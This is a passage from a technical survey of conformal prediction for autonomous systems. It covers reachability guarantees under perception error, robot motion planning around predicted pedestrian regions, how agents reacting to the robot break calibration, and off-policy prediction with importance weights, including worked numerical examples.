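| One limit per time step | 0.225 | 1,044 |
| 2 optimized regions | 0.456 | 2,405 |
| 3 optimized regions | 0.203 | 2,084 |
| 5 regions of equal size | 0.520 | 19,824 |
| 5 optimized regions | 0.163 | 2,729 |
| 7 optimized regions | 0.115 | 5,249 |

A single limit is useless here because the car could be almost anywhere between the start and the goal. Limits set separately for seven optimized regions are about half as wide as the time-based limits but take five times as long to compute. The extra time is spent when the set of possible states crosses a boundary between regions, because the tool then has to follow each part separately.

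Waite and colleagues tried several optimization methods and up to seven regions. To keep the 95% guarantee, a user who wants the narrowest result should choose it using separate trajectories.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, improve the method by allowing unequal shares of the permitted error, so that a region with a few very large perception errors can get a larger share and a much lower limit. They also merge sets of possible states that largely overlap, which makes the result slightly less tight but much faster to compute. This let them apply the method to a one-tenth-scale racing car that navigates with a laser scanner. The regions were again much smaller than with time-based limits.

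### Rare states far from the region

A region that contains 99% of trajectories may still be far from some states that the system can reach. If a drone drifts 50 metres off course in one flight out of a thousand, a 99% region need not extend anywhere near that point. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, ask when a limit on the missed probability also limits the missed distance. They study systems that start from a random state and then follow fixed equations without further noise. (With Gaussian noise at every step, as in the quadcopter test, no bounded region could contain every possible state.)

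They show that three conditions are enough.

- The set of starting states has no thin spikes or sharp corners. At every point on its boundary, a ball of some fixed radius fits inside the set and touches that point.
- The dynamics have a Lipschitz constant L, so two nearby states move apart by at most a factor of e^(LT) in time T.
- The random choice of a starting state does not neglect any part of the set. Its probability density is everywhere at least a share c of the uniform density.

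Together, these conditions ensure that a small ball around any reachable state has a minimum probability. For a system with d state variables, a ball of radius r has a probability of at least

c · (r/(2R·e^(LT)))^d,

where R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set. A region that misses less probability than this cannot miss the whole ball, so every reachable state is within distance r of the region.

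If d = 2, c = 1, LT = 1 and r is a tenth of R, the region must miss less than 0.034% of the probability. The marginal guarantee is not enough, because this limit has to hold for the particular region in use. Establishing this with a PAC guarantee at 95% confidence takes about 8,900 calibration trajectories. With 12 state variables, as in the quadcopter, the permitted miss rate falls to about 2 × 10⁻²¹, which no feasible amount of data could establish.

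A better method cannot remove this difficulty in general. An enormous region would contain every reachable state, so Liu and colleagues require that the region also extend no more than r beyond the reachable set. They prove that for some systems satisfying the three conditions, any method that uses N independent samples fails with probability greater than δ if

N < (R·e^(LT)/r)^d · ln(1/(2δ)) / 2^(d+1).

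With the same values and δ = 0.05, this is about 213 samples for two state variables and 46 trillion for twelve. The number needed also grows exponentially with the length of the prediction.

They tested how fast the error falls on simulated robot arms. The fitted trend implies that halving the largest distance error takes about 12 times as many samples for an arm with two links (four state variables), and about 65 times as many for an arm with four links. A method that searches for starting states with extreme outcomes reduced these factors to about 7 and 23. The lower bound does not apply to such a search, because its samples are not independent, but the factor still grew with the number of variables.

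The first condition matters in practice too. In another experiment, the starting states filled either a disc or a star of similar diameter. For the star, the error was larger and almost stopped falling as the number of samples grew.

Knowing the dynamics reduces the problem. In the mountain car example, the reachability tool covers every permitted starting position, including those missing from the calibration data, as long as the perception errors stay within their limits. With a surrogate model, the verifier also covers every starting state, but only for the surrogate. If the surrogate is badly wrong in a rarely sampled part of the starting set, the true path from there can end far outside the region.

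## Does the guarantee hold once a controller acts on the prediction?

A robot that plans its route around a prediction region may change the behaviour of the people whose paths it predicted. If they move as they would have without the robot, the guarantee carries over to the robot's safety. If they react to the robot, the guarantee holds only when the calibration data contain the same reactions.

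### Planning around the regions

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, describe a robot that must reach a goal within T time steps without hitting any pedestrians. The engineers have recorded many pedestrian trajectories in the same kind of scene. They train a predictor on some of these and use the rest for calibration.

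1. Before the run, compute a conformal radius for each step at which the robot will make a prediction and each later step that it will predict. The score is the largest prediction error among the pedestrians, and each radius may fail with probability δ/T.
2. During the run, observe the pedestrians and predict their positions for the next H steps.
3. Find the cheapest sequence of control inputs that keeps the robot at a safe distance from every point in every region. The cost may be travel time or speed, for example.
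4. Carry out only the first input, then return to step 2.

Engineers call this repeated planning "model predictive control". If the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a pedestrian and the prediction region has a radius of 0.7 metres, the plan has to stay at least 1.2 metres from the predicted position. As long as the pedestrian is inside the region, the true distance is at least 0.5 metres.

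If the robot's actions do not influence the pedestrians, the guarantee holds however the robot uses the prediction regions, because whether the regions contain the pedestrians depends only on the pedestrians. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the regions contain them, and every plan that avoids the regions is then safe.

### Fixed and revised plans

The robot could also make one plan at the start and follow it to the end. Lindemann and colleagues prove that this is safe with probability at least 1 − δ if a plan exists that avoids all the regions predicted at the start. But the regions for late steps are large, so the robot has to take long detours or finds no plan.

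When the robot replans at every step, the theorem gives the same probability, but its proof uses only the T prediction regions that lie one step ahead, because the robot carries out only the first input of each plan. The regions further ahead still help to keep the robot out of places from which it could not continue safely.

The first test used three simulated pedestrians over 20 steps, or 2.5 seconds, with a 95% target and 2,000 calibration trajectories. The regions predicted at the start contained the whole path in 498 of 500 test cases. Coverage above the target is typical when the allowed error is split across the steps. Revising the plan lowered the average cost from 414 to 367.

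### When no plan is feasible

The theorem for revised plans assumes that step 3 has a solution every time. In a crowd, the regions may block every route, and a robot that plans cautiously may stop moving. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. The theorem does not specify what the robot should do then, and stopping is not always safe, for example in the middle of a junction.

The 95% guarantee also does not apply to the feasible runs alone, just as a runtime monitor's guarantee does not apply to the approved runs alone. If half of the runs stay feasible, up to 10% of those could be unsafe.

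The second test by Lindemann and colleagues shows how quickly the problem arises. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car crossed a junction with four pedestrians. No fixed plan was feasible, so the car replanned twice a second for 30 seconds, looking five seconds ahead each time. The researchers let the planner break the distance constraint at a penalty, so that step 3 always had a solution. They used the smallest radius found for each number of steps ahead, and split the 5% error over 30 steps although the run had 60. The union bound would then give only 90% for the whole run, even without the other two changes. The car broke the safety constraint in one of 100 runs, a good result, but the theorem does not cover this version of the planner.

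In *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tune the confidence level automatically so that a feasible plan remains. This keeps the robot moving, but the user no longer chooses the probability of safety. In a dense crowd, the highest confidence level that leaves a route open may be unacceptably low.

### Tasks in temporal logic

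Many tasks involve more than keeping a distance at each moment. A delivery robot may have to reach a door within 30 seconds and stay at least a metre away from everyone until it gets there. *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to plan for such tasks. The tasks are written in signal temporal logic, the language that runtime monitors use for requirements. The "uncontrollable agents" are people or vehicles whose intentions the robot neither knows nor controls.

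They first compute regions that contain all agents at all steps with probability at least 1 − δ. To avoid splitting δ across agents and steps, they score each trajectory by its largest weighted prediction error over all agents and steps. For three agents, 20 steps and δ = 5%, this requires at least 19 calibration trajectories, instead of the 1,199 needed if δ were split equally.

The planner then introduces a yes-or-no variable for each basic condition at each step, such as "the robot is at least a metre from person 2". The variable may be "yes" only if the condition holds wherever the agents are within their regions. Further constraints combine these variables into one for the whole task, following the task's "and", "or" and time terms. An optimizer searches for control inputs that make this final variable "yes". If it succeeds, the robot completes the task with probability at least 1 −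 δ.

The search can fail even when a safe plan exists. To satisfy "A or B" at some step, the planner requires one of the two conditions to hold over the whole region. If A holds in one half of the region and B in the other, "A or B" is certain to be satisfied, but the planner's requirement is not met.

Revising the plan is harder for such tasks than for avoiding collisions. A robot that has kept its distance so far can replan without considering its past, but one that has to visit two places must account for which it has already visited. Yu and colleagues also give a version that replans at every step. They prove that, with high probability, it completes the task and always has a feasible plan at the next step.

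### When pedestrians react

Both planners assume that the robot's actions do not change the distribution of the other agents' trajectories. Lindemann and colleagues argue that this is approximately true of a car that drives cautiously. Their experiments could not test the assumption because the pedestrians followed prerecorded trajectories and could not react to the robot.

Pedestrians' reactions to the robot do not break exchangeability if the engineers recorded the calibration data with the same controller that the robot uses in deployment. But the controller depends on the radius, and the engineers need the recordings to compute the radius. Once they put the new radius into the controller, the robot drives differently, the pedestrians respond differently, and the prediction errors no longer have the distribution they had in the calibration data. New recordings give a new radius, which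 changes the controller again.

The resulting regions can be too large or too small. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, simulated vehicles that predict and avoid each other. Only one vehicle planned around conformal regions in the two-vehicle test, but all three did in the three-vehicle test. The table gives the share of predictions whose region missed the true position, and the share of runs in which the vehicle reached its goal in time without a collision.

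| Method | Two vehicles: misses (limit 15%) | Two vehicles: success | Three vehicles: misses (limit 10%) | Three vehicles: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrate repeatedly | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrate and retrain the predictor | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, a single calibration produced prediction regions so large that some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles, the same procedure had a miss rate four times the allowed limit.

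### A budget for the reaction

Lindemann and colleagues suggest bounding the f-divergence between the calibration and deployment distributions and enlarging the regions accordingly. This can cover only a very small shift when a planner splits its permitted error over many steps. In their 20-step test, each region could fail only 0.25% of the time, so allowing for a total variation distance of 0.25% would already make every region infinite. With a single score for the whole path, like the one Yu and colleagues use, the regions would become infinite only at 5%.

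The engineers must also choose the budget before they know the plan, so the budget must cover the pedestrians' reactions to every plan the robot might adopt, including abrupt ones.

### Recalibrating until nothing changes

Binny and Dixit instead repeat the cycle of driving, recording and recalibrating. To avoid large jumps, they set each new radius to a weighted average of the old one and the one computed from the latest recordings. The process converges to a single radius if any change in the radius shifts the next computed one by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of that amount. At that radius, the controller in use is the one that produced the calibration data, so the ordinary guarantee applies.

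There is no guarantee before convergence, and convergence may not last. In both tests, the process met the stopping rule after four rounds. But with three vehicles, the regions began to change again when the researchers continued without retraining the predictor. The miss rate in that case was also slightly above its limit.

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) runs the cycle in a simulator while the robot is moving. The robot makes a plan, simulates how people would react to it, computes new radii from the simulated errors and plans again. It repeats this for a set number of rounds, or until the plan and radii stop changing, and then carries out the final plan. If it finds no feasible plan, it uses the last feasible one, but the guarantee no longer holds once that plan runs past the prediction horizon.

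In 100 tests with ten simulated people, the regions contained a person's whole predicted path 93% of the time. Radii computed in advance from simulations without a robot did so 85% of the time, and two versions of adaptive conformal inference did so 89% and 91% of the time. The better coverage did not make the robot safer in these tests. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 98% of cases, compared with 99% when it used the radii computed in advance.

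The formal guarantee is much weaker than these figures. It requires convergence and a feasible plan, and it then says that the probability of safety over one prediction horizon is at least 1 − αNT, where N is the number of people and T the number of steps predicted. With α = 5% and five steps, this bound is 75% for one person and negative for ten, so the theorem gave no guarantee in the tests.

One round of simulation worked about as well as three or ten. Huang and colleagues attribute this to using the same model of human motion in the robot's simulator and in the tests. Real people would move differently from the simulated ones, so the guarantee would need a separate allowance for that.

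### Limiting each change of plan

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim for a guarantee in every round, before the process has converged. Their robot follows a fixed plan many times in the same situation, and they call each such series of runs an episode. The first episode uses a radius large enough to be safe. Each later radius has two parts:

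next radius = q + β · (largest change in any control input),

where q is the conformal threshold from the latest episode and β limits how far a change of plan can move the pedestrian. The second part works like the correction for an attacker who can move an input by a limited distance, with the change of plan in the attacker's role. If the new plan respects the enlarged region, the next episode is safe with probability at least 1 − α. This is a PAC guarantee, so it can fail with probability δ over the latest recordings.

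The formula is circular too, because the new plan depends on the new radius. One solution is to search for the smallest radius that satisfies it, computing a plan for each candidate. A faster one assumes that changing the radius by some amount changes the plan by at most L times as much. With κ = βL below 1, the next radius is

(q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r, and (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r,

where r is the current radius. For r = 2 metres, q = 1.1 metres and κ = 0.5, the next radius is 1.4 metres. The radius shrinks by 0.6 metres, so the change of plan can move the pedestrian by at most 0.3 metres, and 1.1 + 0.3 = 1.4.

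The first test simulated a car passing a pedestrian who steps away from it, while the predictor assumes the pedestrian walks straight on. With a 90% target and 1,000 runs per episode, the radius shrank and settled near 0.78, and coverage stayed at or above the target. When the researchers calibrated only once, the radius was about 0.54 and coverage fell almost to zero. Coverage was also almost zero at first when they recalibrated in every episode but left out the second part of the formula, though it recovered once the radius stabilized. A miss does not necessarily mean a collision here, because the pedestrian moves away from the car.

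In the second test, a quadcopter flew among five others. The radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five episodes, and coverage stayed above 90%. But the methods without the correction had no collisions either. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions among similar vehicles, so their behaviour hardly depended on the change of plan. They also prove that the radius converges if κ is below 1/3, but κ was 0.6 in this test, so the theorem does not explain why the radius settled.

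The assumptions are hard to satisfy in practice. The proof's formula for β compounds the pedestrian's reaction at each step, so β can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. In the car test, if the car and pedestrian stay at least the required 0.8 apart, the formula gives a β of about 190 over 50 steps. Changing the car's velocity by 0.01 would then add 1.9 to the radius. The experiment therefore probably used a much smaller β estimated from data, which the paper allows but the safety theorem does not cover.

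A constant L may not exist. When a robot can pass a pedestrian on either side, a slightly larger radius can make the other side the better choice, and the plan then changes abruptly. The paper derives L only for convex problems with a single best plan, and constraints that keep the robot away from an obstacle are usually not convex. The slower search does not need L, so it can still guarantee safety in each episode if β is valid, but the proof of convergence no longer applies.

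### Adjusting the radius during the run

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, use adaptive conformal inference inside a model predictive controller. A prediction for five steps ahead can be checked only five steps later, so their algorithm works with delayed observations. They tested it on a simulated drone that avoids a flying frisbee.

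This is the only repair here that does not assume any limit on how people react, because its long-run limit on misses holds without assumptions about the data. Huang and colleagues object that a robot crossing a crowd does not have time for the average miss rate to settle.

The method also conflicts with planning, because its proof relies on the prediction regions becoming infinite after too many misses, and no robot can plan around an infinite region. If the robot moves anyway, the miss rate stays within the bound, but the bound no longer limits collisions at those steps.

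### Training the controller with its safety check

The methods above add regions to an existing planner. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, from February 2026, trains a control policy so that its safety is easier to prove. The policy is a neural network that maps each state to an action, and the system's equations are unknown. The method, ReCORS, has three parts.

1. Train a second network to predict the next state from the current state and action.
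2. Use conformal prediction to bound this network's errors over the required number of steps. A reachability tool then checks that every state the system could reach within these bounds is safe. A separate statistical bound accounts for the unknown distribution of starting states.
3. Adjust the policy and the prediction network together, rewarding both good performance and a longer period of provable safety.

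The third part needs a measure of safety that changes smoothly with the networks' weights. A conformal threshold is awkward to use here because it is computed by sorting scores, so another network approximates the error bounds during training. The final check still needs the conformal bounds.

The researchers compared ReCORS with other methods for safe reinforcement learning on seven control tasks, which involved balancing a pole on a cart, following a lane, flying a drone and navigating around obstacles. ReCORS gave the strongest provable guarantees and kept the average reward high. Unlike several earlier methods, it does not assume that the system's behaviour changes smoothly with its state, and it allows random dynamics.

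Training does not remove the circular dependence, because each change to the policy leads the system into different states, where the prediction network may be less accurate. The error bounds hold for the finished policy only if the calibration trajectories come from that policy. Engineers can collect these trajectories by freezing the policy and running it, and must repeat this after any later change.

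## Can recorded data tell us what a new policy will do?

An engineer can run a new controller to collect calibration data, but a hospital can't try out an unproven treatment rule for that purpose. It may instead have years of records from patients treated under the old rule. The old rule, which produced the data, is called the behaviour policy, and the new rule, whose outcomes the hospital wants to predict, is called the target policy. Because the two policies differ, recorded and future cases are not exchangeable.

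### The average outcome and the next one

Most research on this problem concerns off-policy evaluation, which Taufiq (2024) defines in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* as estimating a target policy's expected outcome from data collected under another policy. The usual estimators give more weight to records that the new policy would have made more likely. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that off-policy evaluation requires data only along the path of the policy being evaluated. Records too limited for finding the best policy may therefore still be enough to evaluate a particular one.

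Off-policy prediction instead gives a range for the outcome of the next case. Suppose the hospital estimates that patients under the new rule will recover in 12 days on average, give or take 0.2 days. Individual patients might still take 4 to 40 days. More records would narrow the range for the average, but not the range for the next patient, which depends on how much patients differ.

### Weighting the calibration scores

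The standard correction comes from *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). It needs each case's importance weight, which is the case's probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the recorded one. In the earlier hospital example, infants made up half of the calibration scans but only 5% of the patients, so an infant's scan has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and any other scan 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The user cannot choose these weights freely, unlike the weights that reduce the influence of old data.

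Weighted conformal prediction works as follows.

1. Compute the score and the weight wᵢ of each calibration example, and the weight w of the new case.
2. Give each calibration score the mass wᵢ/(w₁ + … + wₙ + w).
3. Give the remaining mass, w/(w₁ + … + wₙ + w), to an infinite score, which stands for the unknown score of the new case.
4. Use as the threshold the smallest score at which the accumulated mass reaches 1 − α.

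If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary split conformal prediction, and the proof for unequal weights is similar. Suppose we see all n + 1 examples but don't know which is the new case. If the data are exchangeable, each example is equally likely to be the new one. Here the calibration examples come from one distribution and the new case from another, so the probability that a given example is the new case is proportional to its weight. The new score therefore falls at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α.

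Suppose there are 99 calibration examples with a weight of 1 each, and the new case has a weight of 5. The total weight is 104, and 90% of that is 93.6, so the threshold is the 94th smallest score instead of the 90th, as it would be with equal weights. If the new case has a weight of 12, the calibration examples have only 99/111 = 89.2% of the total weight. No finite score then reaches 90%, so the interval is infinite. With these calibration examples, the largest weight that allows a finite 90% interval is 11.

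Unequal calibration weights also make the threshold less stable, because it depends mostly on a few examples. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same information. For 100 of the hospital's scans, half of them from infants, the effective sample size is about 55.

### One decision per case

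The simplest setting for these methods is a contextual bandit, where each case consists of a context (such as a patient's medical history), one action and one outcome. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) applies weighted conformal prediction to this setting in a method called COPP.

COPP predicts the outcome from the context alone, before anyone has chosen an action. Changing the policy leaves the mix of patients as it was but changes the outcomes that a given patient is likely to have. The weight therefore depends on the outcome y as well as the context x:

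w(x, y) = Σₐ P(y | x, a) π*(a | x) / Σₐ P(y | x, a) πᵇ(a | x),

where πᵇ is the behaviour policy, π* is the target policy and the sums run over the possible actions a.

For example, suppose a clinic used to assign 80% of patients to drug A and 20% to drug B at random, and now wants to swap those shares. A certain patient recovers in exactly ten days with probability 0.3 on drug A and 0.1 on drug B. That outcome has probability 0.26 under the old policy and 0.14 under the new one, so its weight is 0.14/0.26, or about 0.54. The ratios for the actions are more extreme, at 0.25 for drug A and 4 for drug B. The weight of an outcome is an average of these ratios over the actions that could have led to it, so it always lies within their range.

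The clinic doesn't know the outcome probabilities, so COPP estimates them. It uses part of the records to train one model of the behaviour policy and another of the outcome given the context and action. It then estimates the weights by drawing many actions from each policy and averaging the outcome model's predictions. Because the new case's weight depends on its unknown outcome, COPP has to compute a separate threshold for each candidate outcome. In the experiments with numerical outcomes, COPP tried 100 candidate outcomes for each case.

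Taufiq and colleagues tested COPP on simulated data with four actions and 5,000 calibration examples. The table shows the results for the larger of two policy changes, with a target coverage of 90%.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 85% | 9.00 |
| COPP with estimated weights | 91% | 9.97 |
| COPP with exact weights | 90% | 9.59 |
| Intervals taken directly from the outcome model | 87% | 8.33 |
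| One weighted interval for all contexts | 94% | 43.12 |
| Separate intervals for each action, combined | 96% | 11.4 |

The correction widens the interval by about 11%. The interval computed without the context is more than four times as wide because it has to cover all kinds of cases at once. Combining one interval per action is valid but conservative, because it doesn't account for how often the new policy chooses each action.

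A change of policy can also raise coverage. In a second test, a system recommended one of five websites, and COPP predicted how relevant the user would find it, on a scale from 0 to 4. The old policy chose a model's top-ranked website half of the time, and the new policies chose it less often. As this difference grew, the coverage of ordinary prediction sets rose from 91% to 96%, while COPP's stayed between 89% and 91%. The ordinary sets were safe here, but larger than necessary.

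### Errors in the weights

Weighted conformal prediction with estimated weights ŵ is exactly valid for some distribution, namely the one for which those weights would be correct. If the total variation distance between that distribution and the true target is at most Δ, coverage is at least 1 − α − Δ. Taufiq and colleagues give the loss as

Δ = ½ · E|ŵ(X, Y) − w(X, Y)|,

where the average is over the recorded data. If the weights are off by 0.1 on average, a 90% interval still has at least 85% coverage.

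The factor ½ is correct only if the estimated weights have been scaled to average 1. Suppose half of the new cases are of a kind that almost never occurs in the records, and the estimated weights are zero for this kind but right for everything else. The average error is 0.5, so using the factor ½ without scaling would give a guarantee of 65% coverage. But if the predictor misses every case of the rare kind, coverage is only 45%. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, prove a bound that needs no scaling, in which coverage falls by at most the full average error. Here it guarantees at least 40% coverage, which is consistent with the actual 45%.

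Mittal and Gupta study a robot's world model, which predicts what the robot's camera will see after a given movement. This action is known at prediction time and is part of the input, so the outcome for a given input does not depend on the policy. The weight is the ratio for the state multiplied by the ratio for the action. A user can estimate it without outcomes by training a classifier to tell recorded inputs from new ones. If the two groups are equally large and the classifier gives an input a 75% probability of being new, the input's estimated weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3.

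They tested this on 192 recorded movements of a physical robot arm. They resampled the movements so that large ones, which the model predicts badly, were rare in calibration and common in testing. At the strongest shift, ordinary 90% sets covered only 55.0% of outcomes. Exact weights restored coverage to 91.0% and learned weights to 90.9%, with a threshold about 8% higher than without any shift. The effective sample size fell from 500 to 73.

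Practitioners often cap large weights to stabilize such estimates. Capping them at 5 reduced coverage to 83.8%, because the capped weights correspond to a different target distribution, with fewer of the difficult cases.

The experiment favoured learned weights because the shift depended on a single number, the size of the movement, and Mittal and Gupta trained the classifier on that number. A user who doesn't know what has changed would need a classifier that works on all the inputs, which would be harder to check. Even in this experiment, Mittal and Gupta's bound based on the classifier's accuracy guaranteed only 66.5% coverage.

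### Selecting records instead

COPP's weights depend on its outcome model, so its intervals can miss their target coverage if that model is inaccurate. Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, avoid the outcome model by selecting records that look as if the target policy had produced them.

If we draw an action from the new policy for each record and keep only the records where it matches the action actually taken, the selected records have the wrong mix of actions. In the clinic example, this keeps 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of all records as drug A cases and 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% as drug B cases. Half of the selected patients received drug B, but the new policy would give it to 80%.

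Zhang and colleagues instead draw the action from an artificial policy proportional to π*/πᵇ. The ratios are 0.25 for drug A and 4 for drug B, so this policy chooses drug A 5.9% of the time and drug B 94.1%. The selection then keeps 4.7% of all records as drug A cases and 18.8% as drug B cases, which is the intended 20% to 80% split. If the behaviour policy depends on the kind of patient, the selection keeps a larger share of some kinds than others, and weighted conformal prediction corrects for this. The weights depend only on the two policies, so when the behaviour policy is known, as in a randomized experiment, the coverage guarantee is exact for any sample size.

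Simple matching works when the target policy always chooses the same action for a given context. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) uses it for policies learned from data. The method calibrates only on records whose action matches the learned policy's choice, and weights them to correct for how often the behaviour policy took that action.

The result of a single selection depends on chance, so Zhang and colleagues also repeat it many times and combine the intervals. Another variant uses every record, weighted by its probability of selection. They tested all versions on an experiment with two million daily users of a short-video app. The company wanted to know how a new rule for showing pop-up windows would affect each user's number of searches. With a 90% target, coverage ranged from 89.6% to 91.0%. In simulations, repeating the selection made the intervals vary much less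 in width. A wrong outcome model worsened COPP's coverage but not the selection method's.

These guarantees are averages over calibration sets. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) gives a PAC guarantee, which holds for the particular data set in use. Its method, PACOPP, keeps each record with probability w/B, where w is the ratio π*/πᵇ for the recorded action and B is the largest value this ratio can take. This rejection sampling leaves independent draws from the target distribution, so the user can apply the ordinary PAC threshold without weights. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' method, PACOPP also works for continuous actions such as drug doses.

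This method keeps only one record in B on average and discards the rest. In the clinic example, B is 4. A PAC guarantee of 90% coverage with 95% confidence needs at least 29 calibration examples, so the clinic would need to set aside about 116 records for calibration. If the behaviour policy has to be estimated, the permitted miss rate also rises by the average error in the ratio.

Wan and colleagues compared the methods on 2,000 simulated records with a coverage target of 80%. COPP generally fell short of the target when they deliberately gave it an outcome model of the wrong form. PACOPP reached the target in most runs, and raising the confidence level from 50% to 99% widened the intervals only moderately.

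### Missing actions and hidden causes

All of these methods require overlap, meaning that the behaviour policy must sometimes take every action that the target policy might take in the same situation. If it never takes one of those actions, calculating the importance weight would require division by zero. Suppose a clinic never prescribed more than 50 milligrams of a drug, and the new policy would exceed this dose for 5% of patients. Even with perfect weights for everyone else, coverage could fall by 5 percentage points, and we could not detect this from the clinic's records, even with more data from the old policy.

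The methods also assume no hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that influence both the action and the outcome. Taufiq's thesis gives the example of doctors who base their decisions on something missing from the data. Suppose that drugs A and B are equally good, and that half of all patients are frail. Within a week, 50% of frail patients and 90% of the others recover. The doctors can see who is frail but do not record it, and they give drug B to 80% of frail patients and 20% of the others. In the recorded data, 58% of patients on drug B recover within a week, but 70% of all patients would if everyone received it.

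Weighting cannot correct this error, because two patients with identical records may have had different chances of receiving the drug. A larger sample would only make the wrong answer more precise. Assigning actions at random removes the problem, which is one reason the short-video experiment was a suitable test. For data without randomization, Taufiq derives bounds on average outcomes that hold for any hidden confounder, but these can only narrow the answer to a range.

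*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that standard weighting also requires a target distribution that does not depend on the calibration data. A hospital breaks this condition if it searches its records for the best treatment rule and then calibrates on the same records. It will tend to choose a rule that happened to look good in those records. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by learning the pop-up rule from one half of the data and evaluating it on the other.

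### Several decisions in a row

Many policies make a series of decisions about the same case, and the ratios for the individual decisions multiply. Suppose doctors used to give a drug at random at half of all visits, and the new policy would give it at 90%. The ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for a visit with the drug and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for a visit without it. A patient who receives the drug at ten visits in a row has a weight of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. Under the new policy, 35% of patients would have this history, but only one in 1,024 recorded patients has it.

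A new case with a weight of 357 gets an infinite 90% interval unless the calibration weights add up to at least 3,213. Since weights average 1 over the recorded data, reaching that total takes about 3,200 patients. For a single visit, the same calculation gives 17 patients.

*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers fields from computational chemistry to climate science, describes this growth in general terms. If the ratios at different steps are independent and have the same distribution, the average squared weight after T steps is the average squared ratio for one step, raised to the power T. In the example, the one-step figure is 1.64 and the ten-step figure is about 141. The effective sample size is roughly the number of records divided by the average squared weight, so after ten steps 10,000 recorded patients would count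 as about 71.

Gaps in the data accumulate in the same way. If the new policy takes an unrecorded action in 5% of decisions, independently each time, about 40% of ten-step histories contain at least one such action.

*Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) extends COPP to a fixed number of steps. The method predicts the total reward from the starting state, so each weight is the ratio of the probabilities of a given total under the two policies. This ratio averages over all histories with the same total, which makes the weights less extreme, but the weights have to be estimated.

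Foffano and colleagues also fix an inefficiency in COPP's intervals. The usual score takes an interval estimated for the behaviour policy and widens it by the same amount on both sides. If the behaviour policy earns about 100 and the new one about 130, an interval that reaches up to 140 must also reach down to 60. They compute a separate threshold for each side, each with half of the permitted error, so the interval can shift towards the new policy's rewards. In tests on a standard inventory problem, where a shop decides how much stock to order, their intervals were shorter than those of existing methods and kept the required coverage.

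The selection method of Zhang and colleagues also extends to several decisions, by keeping only records that match the artificial policy at every step. In the example of the drug given at each visit, each step would halve the number of records, so about two of 2,000 patients would remain after ten visits. In their simulations of three to five decisions with 2,000 records, coverage was generally close to the target, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is inefficient for long sequences and leave the problem open. Using all the records with weights helps to some extent.

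### Rewards that never end

When a task has no last step, researchers define the return as the sum of all future rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. Nobody can observe this full sum, so it can't be used to compute a calibration score.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the full return with a pseudo-return, which adds up the rewards recorded over k steps and uses a random draw from a learned model for the rewards after that. The algorithm selects k-step stretches of the recorded trajectories with probabilities proportional to their importance weights. Each weight is a product of only k ratios, however long the task lasts. The algorithm then calibrates on the pseudo-returns, repeats the selection and calibration many times, and combines the resulting intervals.

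With estimated weights, the guaranteed coverage in the limit of infinite calibration data is

1 − α − (weight error) − √(2Lγᵏ · W),

where the weight error is half the average error in the weights, L is an upper limit on the density of the returns, and W is the expected Wasserstein distance between the true and learned distributions of the return, taken at the worst state. For γ = 0.8, L = 0.2 and W = 0.1, the last term is about 18 percentage points at k = 1 and 11 at k = 5. A larger k relies less on the model, but it makes the weights more extreme. With a ratio of 1.8 per step, the largest weight rises from 1.8 to about 19.

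In two simulated environments, coverage was close to the 90% target for every k from 1 to 5, and the intervals became wider as k grew. Intervals taken directly from the learned model had coverage below the target. The method also came close to 90% on the mountain car task. But the policy changes in these tests were small. In one, the probabilities of moving between two states changed from 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.5 and 0.7, so no single-step ratio exceeded 1.5. The results are weak evidence of how well the method would work for a new policy that behaves very differently.

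### When other agents respond

If a self-driving car changes its policy, the cars and pedestrians around it will move differently too. This reaction undermines planners calibrated on people who could not react to the robot. In *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues (2024) show that importance weighting can handle the reaction without modeling it. Their method, MA-COPP, predicts a region for the joint trajectory of all agents when one or more switch to a new policy.

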